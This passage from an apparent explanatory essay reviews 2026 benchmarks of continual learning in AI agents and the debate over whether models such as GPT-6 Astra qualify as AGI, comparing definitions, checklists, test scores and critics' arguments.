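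Notes also have advantages, since people can read them, correct mistakes and delete one entry without affecting the others. Lampinen's experiments with invented facts showed that a model can use a fact in its input more flexibly than one in its weights. However, the input has limited space, and some skills are hard to put into words. A beekeeper, for example, would struggle to write down exactly how hard to grip a frame.

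Periodic retraining avoids some of these limits, but a model can become less and less suited to its work between versions. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) makes this argument for systems that use reinforcement learning and proposes that the learner should decide when and how to update itself.

Lampinen thinks combining these methods might be enough, with a model writing notes, looking them up when it needs them, and later training on them. But he also thinks something more basic may be missing. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, much as Harlow's monkeys learned new problems faster after hundreds of earlier ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they can't learn a whole new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest.

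### Do agents improve with practice?

A strong model can do well at a series of tasks without learning anything from them. To test for learning, researchers therefore need to compare an agent that keeps its history with a copy that starts fresh on each task.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues did this for six kinds of work in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). In one, an agent had to answer 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. The database listed prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that discovered this early could answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, so the agent also had to discard some of what it had learned.

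The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves. If an agent would score 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and scores 55 with its history, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in its input, averaged 25.4%. When the same model kept notes instead, it gained 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, though, a tool that saved and retrieved memories did as well as the full history, at about 20%.

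Agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. The best system barely improved at poker or at drawing conclusions from medical studies. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that updates a model's weights.

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and healthcare. Keeping experience from earlier tasks helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field. They also tested whether writing reusable instructions, or "skills", helped two models in three fields. On average, the models scored 0.47 out of 1 when they started afresh, 0.57 when they kept their history, and 0.57 when they maintained a library of skills.

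Some of these gains may come from learning how to present an answer. On healthcare questions that required an exact answer, one model's score rose from 32% to 86%, but it may have learned more about the expected wording than about medicine. Written skills did help with set procedures and precise formats. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *SkillLearnBench* that such skills helped with clear, repeatable work but less with open-ended tasks.

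*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience makes agents better at a simple kind of research. Five agents built prediction programs for series of related problems, usually with 30 minutes per problem. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents that remembered earlier problems led fresh copies of themselves by an average of 24.0 points out of 100. By the deadline, the average lead had fallen to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead.

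Memory therefore mostly saved time. The early lead also looks larger than it was, because an agent scored zero until it submitted something that worked, and two of the agents with memory reached that point about nine minutes sooner than their fresh copies. Still, Lampinen thinks models lack exactly this ability to learn faster because of earlier experience. On artificial problems the benefit seemed to grow as the series went on, but each series had only five problems, and the researchers ran most of the comparisons only once.

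*Continual Learning Exam* is more like a job, with 120 series of five assignments in which later assignments build on earlier ones. In one series, an agent works out which bug fixes a computer chip needs, applies them, and later writes a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, completed 47.67% of the assignments when it could revise a failed attempt once. It completed all five assignments in 28 series.

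These scores measure how well the agents did the work, but not how much they learned from it, because the researchers didn't run copies without memory for comparison. Later assignments also had more requirements, and once an agent failed one assignment in a series, the rest counted as failures too. The whole exam took the best agent about 59 hours of working time, which is long for a test of AI but too short to show whether an agent would still be improving after a year on the job.

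### Changing the weights during use

Some researchers are building systems that update their weights as people use them. *CLaaS* (2026) describes one that works behind an ordinary chat interface, collects an agent's interactions, and trains the model on them in the background.

Such training could also make notes more useful. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studied both approaches, and its findings suggest that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use the experience they have kept. In the office with a new temp every day, this would be like training the temps to use the file better.

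Companies have another reason to keep weights fixed, even if they can prevent forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of its certification, rather than the computing power required. Test results, security reviews and outside approvals apply only to one version. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the released file. But learning still changes how the model behaves, so the old tests may no longer be a good guide to what it does.

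Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* raises the same problem for safety, because many methods of evaluating and controlling AI assume that the model doesn't change. If a million customers each had a copy that learned from their own work, the developer would soon have to check a million different models that kept changing.

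## Do present systems count as general?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told a news conference that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, followed the same month by saying that "AGI has arrived".

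Neither of them named a definition or a test, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The paper is from the AGI Society, a group of AGI researchers with its own conference and journal. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have built AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* adds that the company's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That standard differs from the ability to learn many kinds of things, because a system could learn as widely as an ordinary person and still do worse than professionals at most jobs.

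The society checked Astra against the tests researchers have proposed since 1950, and found direct results for only some of them. Astra did extremely well at ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, at least when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. The society relied on earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a study in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego. The society also relied on earlier models for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain by the way they built it.

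Other abilities on the society's list remain untested in Astra. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the society thinks the published evidence doesn't yet support calling Astra AGI, and that it distinguished untested abilities from failures. That distinction is sensible because a model may be good at a task nobody has given it yet.

The evidence also has to come from one system. Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. If Astra got credit for both, any company could present a collection of specialized systems as one general system.

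### Ten abilities, ten points each

One way to judge a system is to list the main human mental abilities and see how many it has. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten abilities from a standard classification of what mental tests measure, made each worth ten points, and scored two OpenAI models.

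| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
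| Storing long-term memories | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Press a button as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would also be reasonable, and the choice makes a big difference. GPT-5 scored zero on storing memories and got all its points from the other nine abilities, which are worth 90 points together. If storing memories were worth 30 points instead of 10, and the other nine shared 70, GPT-5's total would drop from 57 to about 44. The researchers also warn that a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

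Very little of the total score measures learning. Storing memories is worth ten points, but working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback is worth only one. Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC Prize's puzzles as a kind of on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points, so a perfect score there would have raised its total only to 60. This is a strange result for anyone who thinks of general intelligence as the ability to learn.

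In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the checklist still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can score a newer model by hand, but different people may reach different totals because some tasks leave room for judgement.

### Percentiles and prize-winning books

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different method, which rates how broad a system is separately from how well it performs. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, a "competent" one at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one as well as the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" one as well as the top 1%. A "superhuman" system beats everyone. A general system must perform at a given level on most mental tasks, including learning new skills, to be rated at that level. They classed Deep Blue as a virtuoso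 at one narrow task and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google makes a similar distinction in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He says a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He therefore thinks AGI arrived with them. Someone who thinks AGI must match an expert will disagree, but the two may agree about everything those models could do.

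Astra is hard to place in Morris's scheme because most of its published scores aren't percentiles. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step office work. That would make Astra at least competent at this work if a typical skilled office worker would score 30%, but not if the worker would score 80%. The research firm Forrester has called Astra an early form of competent AGI, but, as Diario TI explains, the firm used its own criteria of learning, collaborating and building tools. Forrester's analysts concede that Astra's learning lasts only one session and that it is still an unreliable collaborator.

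Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, co-authored the ten-ability checklist but prefers a list of difficult tasks. He and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, chose ten very different ones and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, turning published proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing a book good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize.

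Astra has made progress on some of these tasks. ARC Prize's games are a little like the video games, though nothing in them moves until the player does. Astra has also converted at least one proof, but the task is to convert any proof a judge picks. OpenAI's published scores don't show whether Astra could write a prize-winning book.

Very few people could write one either. A system that managed eight of the ten feats would be impressively broad, but one with only five might still be broader than most people. The list is therefore more useful for confirming that a system is general than for ruling it out. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus thinks Astra has improved in areas such as programming but still falls short of the usual definitions of AGI, and that announcing AGI without defining it only confuses the debate.

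AI researcher Toby Walsh told the ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

### Comparing machines with ordinary people

In February 2026, seven months before the launch of Astra, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. Their article was titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*

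Chen and his co-authors think we should judge machines' intelligence the same way we judge people's. No individual can do everything, but we still regard people as generally intelligent because each person can do many kinds of thing reasonably well. We also can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge their intelligence by what they say and do.

As Johnson explains, they sort the evidence into three levels. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They say the best language models have reached the first two, and conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". In their view, critics who demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary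 discoveries are asking more of machines than they would of any person.

That complaint is fair when a test requires a Pulitzer Prize, but there can be good reasons to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argues that we trust our inferences about other people partly because we know they are built like us. For example, a short driving test on a dry day is reasonable evidence that a person will manage in the rain, because people who can drive on dry roads can usually drive on wet ones. A self-driving car that passed the same test would need another one in the rain, because nobody yet knows which of its abilities go together.

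Maudlin also points out that a huge table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so good answers don't guarantee intelligence. But this is weak evidence against language models, because they can handle sentences full of nonsense words that appear in no earlier text.

Alfredo Vannacci makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind* (2026). He says that we have no alternative explanation for people's intelligent behaviour, whereas we can explain a language model's behaviour by the way it predicts tokens. However, knowing what a model was trained to predict doesn't tell us how it solves a particular problem. Natural selection shaped the brain by favouring animals that left more descendants, and nobody takes this as proof that the brain isn't intelligent.

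In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus mainly object that the four academics have weakened the meaning of AGI. The three critics say it used to mean flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that high test scores don't establish such competence because developers can train models on very similar material. They describe an experiment in which language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back, while the models still answered confidently.

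The three critics are right that matching answers can hide important differences. But the experimenters discovered this difference by looking at behaviour, so their finding is a reason to use better tests rather than to stop judging by behaviour. The critics also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, an odd choice because Legg and Hutter cared only about results. The critics wrote before Astra mastered ARC Prize's secret games, and mastering those is much better evidence of coping with the unfamiliar than passing an exam is.

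Their economic evidence is weaker still. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but even a very capable machine could have a small effect if it were expensive or companies were slow to adopt it. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

LeCun doesn't think people have general intelligence, which conflicts with the first step of the *Nature* argument. For him, a machine that matched people wouldn't have it either. The article sets this position aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. That seems reasonable, since his disagreement with Hassabis was largely about the word. His proposal to measure how quickly systems learn new tasks is more useful, because the *Nature* argument leaves out learning speed.

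In *Nature*, Chen and his co-authors answer the objection that models need far more data than children. They say that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who took one year. That is true of their chess, but if both took up the violin, most people would expect the one-year master to learn faster. Chen and his co-authors make a good case that language models have a wide range of skills, but a much weaker case that the models can learn as people do.

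### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

Both the ten-ability checklist and Morris's levels leave out physical skills, so a machine could get full marks on the checklist without being able to build a hive like a bee or a dam like a beaver. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the earliest idea of AGI included physical work such as fixing a car, but most researchers narrowed the idea when robotics fell behind the rest of computing.

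The coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, still reflects the older idea. As Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes it, a machine passes if it can go into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It would have to find the coffee, work out how an unfamiliar coffee maker opens and avoid breaking anything. A language model can't attempt this without a robot.

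Chen and his co-authors reply that Stephen Hawking did physics while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought his disability made him less intelligent. This is a good reason not to require a body. But the philosopher Daniel Story points out in Daily Nous that Chen and his co-authors begin with the idea that AGI can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and controlling one's movements is arguably one of those tasks.

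Failing to make coffee is weak evidence about the mind of a machine without arms, just as failing to speak is weak evidence about the mind of Descartes's dog, which lacks the throat for speech. A fairer test would connect the machine to a robot it had never used and measure how much practice it needed. The AGI Society lists long-standing tests for robots and self-driving cars, but results from other machines, such as Waymo's cars, can't show how well Astra would do. Until someone runs that kind of test, the claim that AGI has arrived covers only work that can be done through a computer, which excludes physical work such as welding and dentistry.

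### Do models' scores rise together?

AI models that do well on one test seem to do well on others, as people do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, one by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, which found that many different abilities rise with the computing power used in pretraining. Abilities that all rise with computing power also tend to rise together, the pattern that produces a general factor.

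The table gives a small example from ARC Prize's recent results. It shows the six models added since mid-August 2026 with scores on all three versions of the test, plus Grok 4.6 from 11 August.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5% | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
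| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.5% | 67.1% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |

The models come in nearly the same order on the second and third tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.86, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Yet three of the seven scored about 10% or less on the third. Some models can be consistently better than others even if none is good at everything. Seven models are also very few, and the three tests have a lot in common.

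A general factor across models could reflect differences in how much companies spend on training. A school with a bigger budget may have a better orchestra and a better football team, even though playing the violin doesn't improve anyone's football. Similarly, training a larger model on more text may improve its law, chemistry and French all at once. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing models trained with the same amount of computing power. If their scores in different subjects still rose and fell together, something other than computing power would have to explain it.

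The ranking of the strongest models also changes from test to test. By OpenAI's figures, Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest tier, by 97.6% to 87.8%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many subjects, Fable 5.1 beat Astra by 65.0% to 57.2%. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score per model, which makes progress easier to follow but hides differences like these.

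### Prime numbers and paperwork

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are no more than 186 apart, down from the earlier bound of 240. In the same announcement, Astra scored 40.9% on OpenAI's own data science tasks and 41.4% on office workflows.

These percentages can't be compared directly, because the designers of each test decide how hard to make it. But the contrast is still odd, because we would expect a person who can improve a famous theorem to be able to do most office work, at least after some training. Writing before Astra, Todd concluded in *Do we already have AGI?* that the models of early 2026 weren't AGI because they were superhuman at some mental tasks and worse than almost everyone at others.

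Part of the explanation is probably that a computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics easy to practise by reinforcement learning. Models are also more likely to fail at long tasks. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it will complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time. A model that is good at each step can therefore still be bad at the whole job. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and correct them.

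Hendrycks and colleagues add that a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses. For example, a model that accepts a very large input can seem to remember last week's work because someone has pasted all of it in. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". The term is a little harsh, since people use notebooks for the same reason. The workaround becomes a problem when the work no longer fits in the input, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect to happen after days or weeks.

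Human ability is also uneven. Many good mathematicians are bad at paperwork, and someone with severe dyslexia may be a brilliant engineer. We still call them generally intelligent because each can learn many other things, and the mathematician could probably learn to fill in a tax return in an afternoon. Being bad at something is evidence against general intelligence only if it persists after good teaching and plenty of practice, and the evidence gets stronger with each such failure.

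To check which kind of weakness Astra has, researchers could pick the office tasks it does worst, give Astra and some inexperienced people the same instructions, and let them all practise for a week with feedback. Astra might well improve less than the people, since the agents that Asawa and colleagues tested gained only modestly from keeping their history. But those agents used older models, so this is a guess. OpenAI can train its next model on office work, and that model may do very well, but this would not show that Astra itself can learn the work, as the mathematician can learn to do his taxes.
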